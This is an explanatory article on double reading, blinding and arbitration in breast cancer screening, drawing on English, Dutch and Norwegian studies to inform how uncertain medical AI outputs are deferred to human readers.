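# Second Readers in Radiology and Pathology as a Guide to Triaging Uncertain Medical AI Outputs

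## The basics of second readings and AI uncertainty

In a second reading, a specialist makes a fresh judgement of a medical image or tissue sample that another specialist has already judged. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and scans, and pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, have long used second readings to catch errors before they harm a patient. Some services have two people read every case, while others select certain cases for a second reading. Hospitals that use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess images now face the same choice about which of the software's outputs a human should check.

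Much of what researchers know about second readings comes from mammography, the use of X-rays to screen for breast cancer. The European standard is two readers per examination, with a third to settle disagreements, as de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) note in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In the United States, one reader is the norm. England has begun to test whether AI can take over part of this work. The EDITH trial opened in November 2026 and is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every mammogram during the trial. If the trial succeeds, some mammograms may later need only one radiologist, as Zhang (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*.

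### One mammogram, from X-ray to follow-up

The National Health Service (NHS) in England invites women to breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, and the woman later receives her results by letter.

The first reader opens the four images and makes a decision. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, readers have four options: nothing abnormal, a technical fault in the images, symptoms the woman mentioned at her appointment, or a visible abnormality that needs investigation. British forms label the first option "routine recall", meaning the woman is invited again in three years, but researchers usually use "recall" to mean calling a screened person back for further tests.

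In double reading, a second reader then judges the same images. The reading is blinded when the second reader cannot see the first reader's decision. In Britain, the second reader starts out blinded, but the reporting system lets them see that decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, warn that a second reader who looks may copy the first reader's decision to recall, so that both decisions reflect only one reader's opinion.

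Next the service compares the two decisions. If both readers found nothing, the woman should get her all-clear within two weeks, under the NHS's *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025). If both want her back, she normally goes on to further tests, though some services discuss these cases first. If one reader would recall her and the other would not, the reading is discordant. Services can also use discordant readings to check what each reader missed, with a Royal College of Radiologists audit template, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, for counting the cancers that one reader found and the other did not.

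When two readers disagree, most European programmes send the case to arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel makes the final decision. This is usually called consensus when the original readers take part. British arbiters see the images together with both earlier opinions. Other programmes skip arbitration and recall every woman either reader flagged.

Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016, since withdrawn) states that an arbitrator can cut unnecessary recalls but cannot find more cancers. When a discordant reading sends a woman to arbitration, one reader already wanted to recall her, and the arbitrator can confirm or cancel that recall. If both readers overlook the same cancer (a shared miss), there is no disagreement and the arbitrator never sees the images.

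A recalled woman should get an appointment at an assessment clinic within three weeks of her screen. Staff there examine her, take more images and, where needed, sample tissue with a needle. Most recalled women do not have cancer and go back to routine screening. A screen-detected cancer is one found because of the screening examination.

The screening service relies on follow-up for everyone else. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. The service may therefore take years to learn about a miss, although it learns about false alarms within weeks.

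### Counting right and wrong decisions

The table follows 1,000 women through one round of screening. Six of them have breast cancer. The counts are made up for illustration.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5 (true positives) | 35 (false positives) | 40 |
| Not recalled | 1 (false negative) | 959 (true negatives) | 960 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, here 5 of 6, or 83%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, here 959 of 994, or 96.5%. Both figures are close to the pooled estimates for double reading in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019).

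The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the programme calls back, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. The cancer detection rate is the number of screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women screened, here 5. England's actual rate in 2024/25 was higher, at 9.0 per 1,000 (19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women), according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, here 5 of 40, or 12.5%.

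Because cancer is so rare in this group, overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 994 women in 1,000 but would miss every cancer. Rarity also makes small changes in specificity important, since a drop of one percentage point means recalling about ten more women without cancer per 1,000 screened, twice the number of cancers the programme finds.

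Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. A service can raise its positive predictive value by recalling only the most obvious cases, and the NHS's *Breast screening supporting information* (2026) warns that a very high value may mean small cancers are being missed and will appear later as interval cancers. A service can also find more cancers by recalling far more women, so the NHS limits the acceptable recall rate to below 9% at a woman's first screen and below 4% at later ones. Its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) states the aim as finding as many cancers as possible with as few recalls as possible.

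A service can calculate its recall rate, detection rate and positive predictive value as soon as the assessment clinics have finished. It must wait longer to calculate sensitivity, because it cannot distinguish the women with false negative results, in the table's second row, from healthy women until their cancers are diagnosed. The sensitivity figure also depends on the length of follow-up. The three studies behind the European Commission's accuracy estimates counted interval cancers over one, two and three years, and the Commission lowered its confidence in the evidence partly for that reason.

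### Why an interval cancer is not always a reading error

Some interval cancers occur without any mistake by the readers, because the tumour grew from nothing visible to a palpable lump between two screens or does not show on a mammogram at all.

To tell these apart, specialists go back to the old images. The NHS guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), calls for at least two reviewers, who must first look at the screening mammograms without seeing the ones taken at diagnosis, because a tumour is easier to see once you know where it was. According to the same guidance, about 3 women in every 1,000 screened in England develop an interval cancer. For roughly 80% of these women, the earlier mammogram showed no cancer. Another 13% had changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them over, and 7% had a cancer that most readers would have detected.

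Estimated sensitivity depends heavily on which interval cancers are counted as misses. If all 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women are counted, alongside about 9 screen-detected cancers, sensitivity is 75%. If only the 7% that are clear reading errors are counted, there is about one miss per 5,000 women screened, and sensitivity is near 98%. The 75% figure describes how well mammography every three years protects women. The 98% figure is closer to a measure of the readers, and it is more relevant to second readings because another person looking at the same four images cannot find a tumour that left no visible trace on them.

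Even that 7% is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for counting a cancer as missed. Hovda and colleagues reviewed interval cancers from the Norwegian programme and classed 24% as missed, a figure reported in Radiology Business' *Radiologists miss 24% of interval breast cancers they could have caught*. This may not mean that Norwegian readers are worse, because Hovda's team examined the screening and diagnostic mammograms together and decided by consensus, while the English rules reserve the worst category for cancers that all reviewers agree they would have recalled. Definitions alone can produce a gap of this size. In *Reclassification of interval cancers and implications for disclosure of audit*, the same 470 interval cancers include 54 false negatives under an old classification and 20 under a new one.

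### Suspicion scores, uncertainty estimates and deferral

Screening software typically marks suspicious spots on the images and gives a score to each spot and to the whole examination. The score for the whole examination, called a suspicion score, is the AI's estimate of how likely disease is. The screening service sets a threshold for this score, above which, for example, the woman is a candidate for recall. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* plans to compare several commercial products of this kind.

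An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to show how unreliable the AI's prediction is on a given case. Suppose a developer trains five slightly different versions of a model and averages their scores. The five versions give one woman scores of 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%, and another woman scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 9%. Both women get a suspicion score of 2%, but the second woman's score is much less reliable, and the spread between the versions' scores is one way to express that.

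A middling suspicion score can still be quite reliable. If half of all lumps with a certain appearance prove malignant, then 50% is the correct score for such a lump, and a needle biopsy will do more to determine whether it is malignant than another look at the image. In practice, the suspicion score and the uncertainty estimate often contain some of the same information, because some methods calculate the estimate from the score.

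Deferral means handing a case from the AI to a human reader. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides without deferral. In 2025, a Dutch team led by Verboom tested a deferral strategy, described in Healthcare in Europe, in which the AI gave each mammogram a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision stood, whether it was an all-clear or a recall; otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Verboom, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*, considered the uncertainty estimate more important than this particular way of dividing the work. RSNA, the North American radiology society that published the study, quoted her at the time as saying "We're not there yet" about sending women home without any radiologist having seen their images.

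Letting the AI decide some cases alone reduces the number of human readings. If it decides 600 of 1,000 mammograms, coverage is 60%, and double reading the other 400 takes 800 readings instead of 2,000. But some of those 600 decisions may be confident errors, which are wrong predictions whose uncertainty estimates are too low to trigger deferral. No person sees these cases, so a missed cancer is discovered only when the woman falls ill or returns for her next screen.

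### What can prompt a second look

Services and researchers have used or proposed seven triggers for a further human reading.

1. Every case. Two people read everything. For England's 2.15 million screened women, that means about 2.15 million extra readings a year.
2. A disagreement between people. A third person looks when two readers differ. Few cases need the third reading, but the service must pay for two readings of everything to discover which ones. The yield can be substantial: in Norway only one of the two radiologists had flagged 23% of screen-detected cancers, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*.
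3. A reader's own doubt. One person reads the case and asks a colleague when unsure. This costs little, and it leaves out every error that the first reader felt sure about.
4. A disagreement between a person and an AI. The AI takes the place of one reader, and a further person looks when the two differ.
5. A high AI suspicion score. Cases near the top of the AI's ranking get an additional reading, even if the first human readers saw nothing wrong.
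6. High AI uncertainty. The AI defers the cases on which its estimate marks its own prediction as unreliable.
7. A random draw. A fixed share of cases gets another reading whatever anyone thought of them.

The random draw looks like the weakest trigger for catching errors. With one missed cancer per 1,000 women, as in the table, a 5% draw requires 50 extra readings per 1,000 women and includes a missed cancer about once in every 20,000 women screened. However, the six other triggers either send every case to a second reader or select cases by some sign of trouble, so only a random draw can check cases without such a sign with few extra readings.

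A second look corrects an error only if the trigger selects the case that contains the error and the reviewer then reaches a better answer than the first. The two success rates multiply, so if a trigger selects half of all missed cancers and the reviewer recognises half of those, three quarters remain missed. A trigger can also work well for one type of error and poorly for another. Arbitration, for example, removes false alarms without finding any more cancers.

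The question is which of these triggers find errors and how much extra reading they require. Most of the large studies come from breast screening, which is unusual because disease is rare, the decision is yes or no, and the service sees the same women again a few years later. None of these conditions applies to a pathologist choosing among a dozen diagnoses for a patient who is already ill.

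## What a second reader and arbitration add in breast screening

In large studies from England and the Netherlands, having a second person read every mammogram led to the detection of a little under one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. When the two readers disagreed, the English centres sent the case to arbitration, while the Dutch service recalled every woman whom either reader had flagged. That choice largely determined how many healthy women went for further tests.

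### Extra cancers and extra recalls

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) used a year of routine records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first readers wanted to recall 38,295 of them (4.76%). Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised that to 49,857 (6.19%), but arbitration reduced it to 32,863 (4.08%). In 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%), only the second reader had asked for the recall.

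The English centres found 627 more cancers and recalled 5,432 fewer women than they would have using the first readers' decisions alone. This required 805,206 additional readings, about 1,280 for each extra cancer. The European Commission's guideline group put the average time for one reading at 33 to 48 seconds, so each extra cancer took 12 to 17 hours of second reading, plus the arbitrators' time.

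The figure of 627 slightly overstates what a second reader and arbitration add. A service with only one reader would have recalled every woman that reader flagged, including those the English arbitrators decided not to recall, and some of those women probably had cancer. The cohort count leaves these cases out because it covers only cancers diagnosed after a recall.

The Dutch study does not have this gap. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 mammograms that 13 radiologists had read in blinded pairs. One reader's opinion was enough for a recall, so every woman with a discordant reading went to a hospital for diagnosis. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised cancer detection from 6.2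 to 7.0 per 1,000 women and false positives from 23.4 to 28.7.

| Per 1,000 women screened | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for discordant readings | Arbitration | Recall all |
| Recalls, first reader alone | 47.6 | 29.6 |
| Recalls, double reading | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Cancers found, first reader alone | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Cancers found, double reading | 8.8 | 7.0 |

In the Dutch study, 13% of the second readers' extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, against 21% of the first readers' recalls. This makes sense, because the first reader had already passed all of the extra cases as normal. The radiologists put about three quarters of the extra recalls in the category for findings that need more imaging, where the risk of cancer is around 7%. For each extra cancer found, six or seven women had tests they did not need, though 69% of the women recalled by the second reader alone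 had only more imaging and no biopsy.

How many extra cancers a second reader finds also depends on who that reader is. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, compared eight Dutch radiologists who each read more than 6,500 screening mammograms a year. Reading alone, the weakest would have caught 51.5% of the cancers and the strongest 75.0%. Second readers found 37 cancers that the first reader had missed, and two dedicated breast radiologists found 25 of those. Years of experience did not explain the differences.

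Neither the English nor the Dutch study observed a radiologist working alone, a weakness that more data of the same kind would not fix. Each used the first reader in a pair as a stand-in, and that reader knew a colleague would look at the same images. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists may read differently without a second reader, and Taylor-Phillips's team makes the same point in Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* First readers might be less careful because they have a partner, and the studies would then overstate what the partner adds. They might also flag more doubtful cases because arbitration will settle them, which would make the recall rate for single reading look worse than it would be.

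### When the second reader knows the first answer

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often second readers copy a first reader's decision when they can see it. When this happens, the service pays for two readings but gets only one judgement. The data covered 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, and for about a third of them the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The records came from a trial of reading order, and *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that changing the order did not change cancer detection.

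On Cooper's estimates, if the first reader wants to recall 1,000 women at their first screen, a blinded second reader agrees to recall about 698 and the other 302 go to arbitration. An unblinded second reader agrees to recall about 747, so only 253 go to arbitration. The 49 additional women who skip arbitration go straight to an assessment clinic, when a third opinion might have spared them the visit.

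English second readers seem to have copied the first reader's recalls but not their all-clears. When the first reader had passed a woman as normal, the second reader recalled her 2.33% of the time if blinded to that decision and 2.32% if not. The results after arbitration fit this pattern. Blinded reading was associated with fewer recalls (3.96% against 4.16%) and a higher positive predictive value (22.1% against 20.6%), while sensitivity was practically the same (82.4% against 82.6%).

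Blinding may not fully explain the lower recall rate. First readers at centres that used blinding also recalled fewer women, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Those centres may have had more experienced staff. But the recall difference also appeared among 179,573 women at six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading, which makes staffing a less likely explanation.

Dutch results point to a larger effect on a different outcome. Cooper and colleagues summarise a study by Klompenhouwer's team of a region that alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading and recalled every discordant case. Sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without. Blinded reading also had fewer interval cancers (1.5 per 1,000 women, compared with 2.1) and a higher recall rate (3.3%, compared with 2.9%). *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura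 and colleagues, 2017) reports that discordant readings made up 57% of recalls in the blinded months and 29% in the unblinded ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the English ones. Where one reader is enough to recall a woman, a second reader who copies a colleague's recall doesn't change what happens to her. Under that rule, unblinded reading can lower sensitivity only if second readers become less willing to recall a woman when they see that a colleague found nothing. Cooper did not see this in England. The difference in recall rules may explain the conflict, because a Dutch second reader who contradicted a colleague's all-clear sent the woman to hospital on that opinion alone, while an English one only asked for a third opinion. Neither team tested this explanation.

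The studies support blinding with or without arbitration. It seems to save some unnecessary recalls when there is arbitration, and it finds more cancers but leads to more recalls when there isn't. Blinding also costs almost nothing, since the English reporting software can already hide the first decision.

### How arbitration works, step by step

All the English centres in Cooper's data sent discordant readings to arbitration. Some also sent cases where both readers wanted a recall, to lower their recall rates. Norway's criterion was much broader. Its radiologists scored each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher from either reader sent the case to a consensus meeting. In an older Dutch arrangement, the two readers first discussed their disagreements and passed on only those they could not settle. *Independent Double Reading of Screening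 Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) reports 332 disagreements among 65,779 women, 149 of which the readers settled by discussion.

Of the 46 centres in the English trial, 13 used a single third reader for arbitration and 33 used a group. The voting rule matters as much as the number of people. The Dutch panel had three radiologists, any one of whom could decide on a recall. In Norway, radiologists at the meeting could dismiss a case scored 3 or higher only if the radiologist who gave that score agreed. Both rules favour recall. A majority vote would dismiss more women, including more with cancer.

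The most detailed count of what arbitrators dismiss comes from *Screening-detected breast cancers* (Hofvind, Geller and colleagues, 2009), which analysed 1,033,870 Norwegian screenings. The readings were discordant in 54,447 of them, and both radiologists gave a score of 2 or more in another 21,928. Consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 screenings. Hackney and colleagues break this total down into 36,380 of the discordant cases (67%) and 3,932 of those both readers had marked (18%).

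The meetings separated the cases well. Of the women they recalled after a discordant reading, 1,326 (about 7%) had cancer, compared with about 24% of those they recalled after both readers had marked the images. Of the women they dismissed, 117 developed an interval cancer (2.9 per 1,000, compared with about 1.7 per 1,000 in the whole programme). They accounted for 6.5% of all interval cancers.

In a British audit, *The value of arbitration in a breast screening programme*, Gilchrist (2004) reviewed 761 arbitrated cases. Arbitrators overruled 80% of the recalls from first readers and 57% of those from second readers. Of the women, 96% returned to routine screening, and 10 of the other 27 had cancer. The gap between first and second readers could reflect seniority, since Cooper and colleagues found that English second readers performed better than first readers and suspected that senior staff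 more often read second. Gilchrist reported no follow-up for the women whose recall was overruled, so the audit cannot show how many of those decisions were right.

Services have little evidence to help them choose among these arrangements. Hackney and colleagues screened 601 publications, kept 26, and found none that compared a single arbitrator with a group. They also found no evidence that groups miss fewer cancers, although British centres tended to assume so. The indirect evidence conflicts. In a Dutch experiment with test cases, groups recalled 74% and single arbitrators 53%, but an older British study found lower recall rates with consensus and more small cancers with arbitration. A dominant member can also sway a group, and people may say what they think their colleagues want to hear. Terminology is inconsistent too, as some researchers use "arbitration" for one person and others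 for a panel.

### How many cancers arbitration gives back

The usual case for arbitration is that it keeps the extra cancers the second reader finds and removes the false alarms. The English totals and a study by Healy's team are consistent with this. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reported that Healy's team found consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. But a service may learn only years later which of the women its arbitrators did not recall had cancer, and only 12 of the 26 studies in Hackney's review had any information on interval cancers.

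A better test of arbitration needs a service that recalls all women with discordant readings, so that their diagnoses are known whatever the arbitrator decides. Klompenhouwer's team used 84,927 mammograms from such a service in the Netherlands. They asked a third radiologist, who did not know the outcomes, which of the women with discordant readings he or she would have recalled. Hackney and colleagues report that, after blinded double reading, arbitration would have cut recalls from 3.4% to 2.2% and raised the positive predictive value from 22% to 31%. It would also have lowered sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%, and detection from 7.5 to 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women.

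That loss of 0.7 cancers per 1,000 is nearly as large as the gain of 0.8 that Coolen and colleagues later measured for the second reader in the same region. The drop in detection could be due to chance (p = 0.258), but the drop in sensitivity probably was not (p = 0.013). Radiologists may also dismiss cases more readily, or less, when no patient depends on the answer.

Two Dutch studies of real decisions found smaller losses, of about 0.05 and 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The radiologists in these studies dismissed fewer women, but a few per cent of those they dismissed had cancer. In the panel study by Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, the three radiologists dismissed 94 women, and 3 of them had cancer at the disputed spot when they returned two years later. In the 2009 study by Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, radiologists also reviewed 713 mammograms that only the radiographers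 (the staff who take the X-rays) had found suspicious. They recalled 122 women and found 36 cancers. Among the 591 they dismissed, 28 cancers came to light later, so the radiologists passed over 28 of 64 cancers even though the suspicious findings had been pointed out to them.

Between 3% and 6% of the women dismissed in the Dutch studies had cancer, compared with 0.3% in Norway. Much of this gap comes from what the researchers counted. The Norwegian figure covers only interval cancers and leaves out any found at the next screen. The Norwegian meetings also discussed 7.4% of all screenings, many of them marked as probably benign, while the Dutch panel system began with disagreements about 0.5% of screenings. Norway's lower figure therefore partly reflects weaker suspicions, which are safer to dismiss.

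English arbitrators cancelled the recall of 16,994 women in the cohort year, and estimates of how many had cancer vary widely. At the Norwegian rate it would be about 50, and arbitration would have kept nearly all of the second reader's benefit. At the rate in the Dutch experiment it would be about 1,000, more than the 627 cancers that only the second reader caught. The actual number is probably well below 1,000, because English readers flag more women than Dutch readers do, so their disagreements must include more weak suspicions. Arbitration still dismisses some cancers along with the false alarms, but the English totals don't reveal how many.

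There is other evidence that avoiding recalls can be harmful. An analysis of some 5 million British screening episodes found more interval cancers where recall rates were lower, according to HealthManagement.org's *Study: Fewer recalls mean higher interval cancer rates*. Hackney's review also describes an English audit of interval cancers. Among those that at least one reader had originally flagged, 36% showed an uncertain or suspicious change on the old images, compared with 19% of those neither had flagged. In some of the flagged cases, a reader had been right but was overruled.

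A narrower use of arbitration seems to do better. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered having the third reader judge only the low-suspicion disagreements, with the others recalled directly. After blinded reading, recalls would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.8%, and sensitivity from 83.2% to 81.2%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. Compared with broader arbitration, this is half the reduction in recalls for less than a third of the loss in sensitivity. The reader's degree of suspicion is useful information that a plain vote of "recall" or "no recall" leaves out.

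### Whether the extra cancers were worth finding

Some critics doubt that women benefit from the additional cancers a second reader finds. Many of these cancers are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some DCIS never becomes invasive. A woman whose DCIS would never have harmed her gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have a breast removed because of it. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and they cannot tell which women it affects.

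The English figures give the critics some support. DCIS made up 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader flagged, against 22.0% of the others. The extra invasive cancers were smaller (14.2 mm on average against 16.7 mm), had spread to fewer lymph nodes and were lower in grade, meaning that their cells looked less abnormal and were likely to grow more slowly. In the Dutch study, 59% of the extra invasive cancers had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. DCIS also made up a larger share of the extra cancers in that study (26% against 18%), but with only 82 extra cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

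The difference between the first and second readers' cancers is modest. About 70% of the extra cancers that second readers found in England were invasive. Of the extra DCIS, 57% was high grade and only 17% low grade, according to the figures that Yee reproduces. Slow-growing forms, meaning low-grade DCIS and the lowest grade of invasive cancer, made up roughly 28% of the second reader's cancers and 21% of the first reader's. Any case against the second reader based on overdiagnosis therefore applies nearly as strongly to the first reader, and so to screening in general.

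High-grade DCIS may well be worth finding. *Interval cancers and duty of candour* describes some evidence from English services that diagnosed more DCIS between 2003 and 2007, where Duffy and colleagues linked the detection and treatment of high-grade DCIS with fewer invasive interval cancers afterwards. This is an association in aggregate data, so other differences between the services could explain it.

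Small size and low grade do not show that the extra cancers are harmless, because a dangerous cancer caught early can also be small. Interval cancers, which are found between screens, are a better guide, because their number would not fall if the second reader found only harmless tumours. The European Commission's group pooled three studies and estimated that double reading lowers the number of interval cancers from 220 to 172 per 100,000 women, with a plausible range of 141 to 209. From a larger set of studies, it estimated that double reading finds 37 extra cancers per 100,000 at screening. The fall of 48 interval cancers does not exactly match the 37 extra cancers, but the estimates suggest that many of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within a couple of years.

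Nobody has shown that double reading saves lives, and the Commission's group found no estimate of its effect on deaths from breast cancer. The University of Warwick has since registered a study, *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening*, of how second readers and lower recall thresholds affected patients.

The reading itself costs little. In the Netherlands a screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went to the radiologists, Coolen and colleagues note. If both readers cost the same, the second added at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per extra cancer found, not counting the additional hospital visits. A shortage of qualified readers is often a bigger obstacle than their pay.

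The Commission's group conditionally recommended double reading with consensus or arbitration. Of the 20 members who could vote, 10 called the benefits small and 9 called them moderate. Fifteen thought the balance probably favoured a second reader. The group expected the most benefit where many of the readers see few mammograms, and noted that pairs of readers who each read 5,000 or more a year mainly produced more recalls and false positives. It did not make a strong recommendation because only one of the available studies used digital mammography and the rest used film.

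## Which errors disagreement can reveal

Arbitrators review only cases on which the two readers disagree, so they don't catch cancers that both readers miss. Two skilled readers may therefore still be a poor safeguard if they tend to overlook the same cancers. The benefit of a second reading depends on each reader's error rate and on how much their errors overlap.

### The arithmetic of two readers

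Suppose two readers each give a yes-or-no answer on the same cases. The first is wrong on a share e1 of them, the second on a share e2, and both are wrong on a share c. The first reader is then wrong alone on e1 − c of the cases, and the second on e2 − c. With only two possible answers, the readers disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so:

share of cases with disagreement = (e1 − c) + (e2 − c) = e1 + e2 − 2c

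On the remaining errors, c, both readers gave the same wrong answer. An arbitrator who settled every disagreement correctly could only reduce the error rate to c. This limit holds for any two readers, human or machine, when the answer is yes or no. Two pathologists choosing among a dozen diagnoses can both be wrong and still disagree, so arbitration may catch some of the cases they both got wrong.

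For missed cancers, e1 and e2 are the shares of cancers that each reader misses. Suppose two readers each miss the cancer in 16 of 64 women who have it, so e1 and e2 are both 25%. If the misses are independent, the second reader misses a quarter of the first reader's 16, so they share 4 misses. The readers disagree on the first reader's other 12 misses.

Two readers' misses can be correlated. The correlation r is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cancers. If each reader misses a share e of cancers, the share that both miss is c = e² + r × e(1 − e). With e = 0.25 and r = 0.5, c is 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.1875, or 15.6%.

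| Correlation between misses | Cancers both readers miss | First reader's misses that surface as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 64 (6.25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| 0.5 | 10 of 64 (15.6%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |
| 1 | 16 of 64 (25%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, disagreements over these cancers fall from 24 to 12. Anyone who preferred the pair that disagreed less often would choose the one that leaves more cancers undetected.

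Two readers' misses can correlate even when blinding prevents them from copying each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. If half of all cancers are easy to see and each reader misses 5% of them, while each misses 45% of the harder half, then each reader misses 25% overall. Both readers miss the same cancer 10.25% of the time, compared with 6.25% if their misses were independent. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model based on this idea, in which a reader's chance of flagging an image depends on that reader's general tendency to flag and on how suspicious the case looks.

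### Shared misses in Norway

Norway's programme offers a good test because neither of its two readers sees the other's score and it records both. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. Either radiologist could send the images to the consensus meeting by scoring them 2 or higher.

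The programme found 3,024 cancers at screening. In 697 of them (23.0%), one radiologist had scored the images as negative. A further 911 women developed interval cancers, which divide as follows:

| What happened at the screening before the interval cancer | Women | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists scored the images negative | 735 | 80.7% |
| The consensus meeting dismissed the case | 117 | 12.8% |
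| The service recalled the woman and found no cancer | 59 | 6.5% |

(The older Norwegian study from 2009 also counted 117 interval cancers among dismissed women, but this is a coincidence.)

Four in five interval cancers therefore arose in women whose images never reached the meeting, so better decisions there could not have helped them. Such decisions might have helped some of the 27,008 women whom the meetings dismissed after discordant readings. Of these, 340 (1.3%) had a cancer diagnosis within two years, 97 between screens and 243 at the next screen. In total, readers had disagreed about 1,037 women with a current or later cancer, and the meetings recalled the 697 whose cancers count as screen-detected.

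Some of the 340 cancers were probably not what the radiologist had flagged. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers after a false-positive recall, in which only 42.9% of the cancers were at the spot that had prompted the recall.

If every interval cancer counts as a miss, the average Norwegian reader missed about 29% of cancers, and the other reader flagged about 35% of those. The correlation between the two readers' misses is then about 0.5, similar to the middle row of the table for 64 cancers. But some interval cancers were not visible on the screening images, and counting them as shared misses overstates how similar the readers' errors were.

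### How many of the cancers were visible

*Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) used a national review in which panels of five radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms, with the images from diagnosis also available. Of 788 invasive interval cancers, 39% showed nothing on the earlier mammogram. Another 32% showed "minimal signs", minor changes that nobody would have expected to lead to a recall, and 28% showed obvious abnormalities and counted as missed. The 24% that Radiology Business reported comes from the same national review, but Tsuruda's team left out DCIS and tumours that did not show on a mammogram even at diagnosis.

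Reviews elsewhere vary a great deal:

- In Britain, *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* reports that 41% of 476 interval cancers were invisible on the earlier images. Only 5% had looked suspicious.
- In Switzerland, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found no visible sign in 69% of 119 cases and classed 31% as potentially missed.
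- In Norway, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. They found nothing that warranted a recall in 41% and obvious findings in 17%.

Roughly two fifths to two thirds of interval cancers thus seem to have been undetectable by any reader. The share that readers should have caught is much less certain, partly because of hindsight.

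Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, tested this by having five radiologists reread 239 old examinations without knowing the outcomes. At least two of the five flagged 2 of the 19 examinations that preceded an interval cancer, 39 of the 91 (43%) that preceded a cancer found at the next screen, and 43 of 90 (48%) from women who had no cancer at either screen. The readers knew this was a review and may have flagged more than usual. Still, a change that looks like a missed cancer in hindsight may also appear in many healthy women, and a service could catch such cancers only by recalling far more people.

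The Norwegian reviews make it possible to re-estimate shared misses under different definitions of a miss. The next table applies Tsuruda's 28% to the interval cancers. Its last row adds cancers found at the next screen, 22% of which Tsuruda's panels classed as missed at the earlier screen.

| Cancers counted as misses | Average reader's miss rate | Misses that the other reader flagged | Correlation |
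|---|---|---|---|
| All interval cancers | 29% | 35% | about 0.5 |
| Interval cancers with obvious earlier signs | 17% | 63% | about 0.2 |
| The same, plus next-screen cancers with obvious earlier signs | 26% | 40% | about 0.45 |

These figures are rough because they leave out women with a false-positive recall and assume, probably wrongly, that obvious signs were equally common whatever the readers' original scores. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, found higher odds of a missed interval cancer after a discordant reading (odds ratio 3.0), so the true number of shared misses may be somewhat lower than the table implies. Even so, under each of these rules, from about a third to nearly two thirds of one reader's misses never show up as disagreement.

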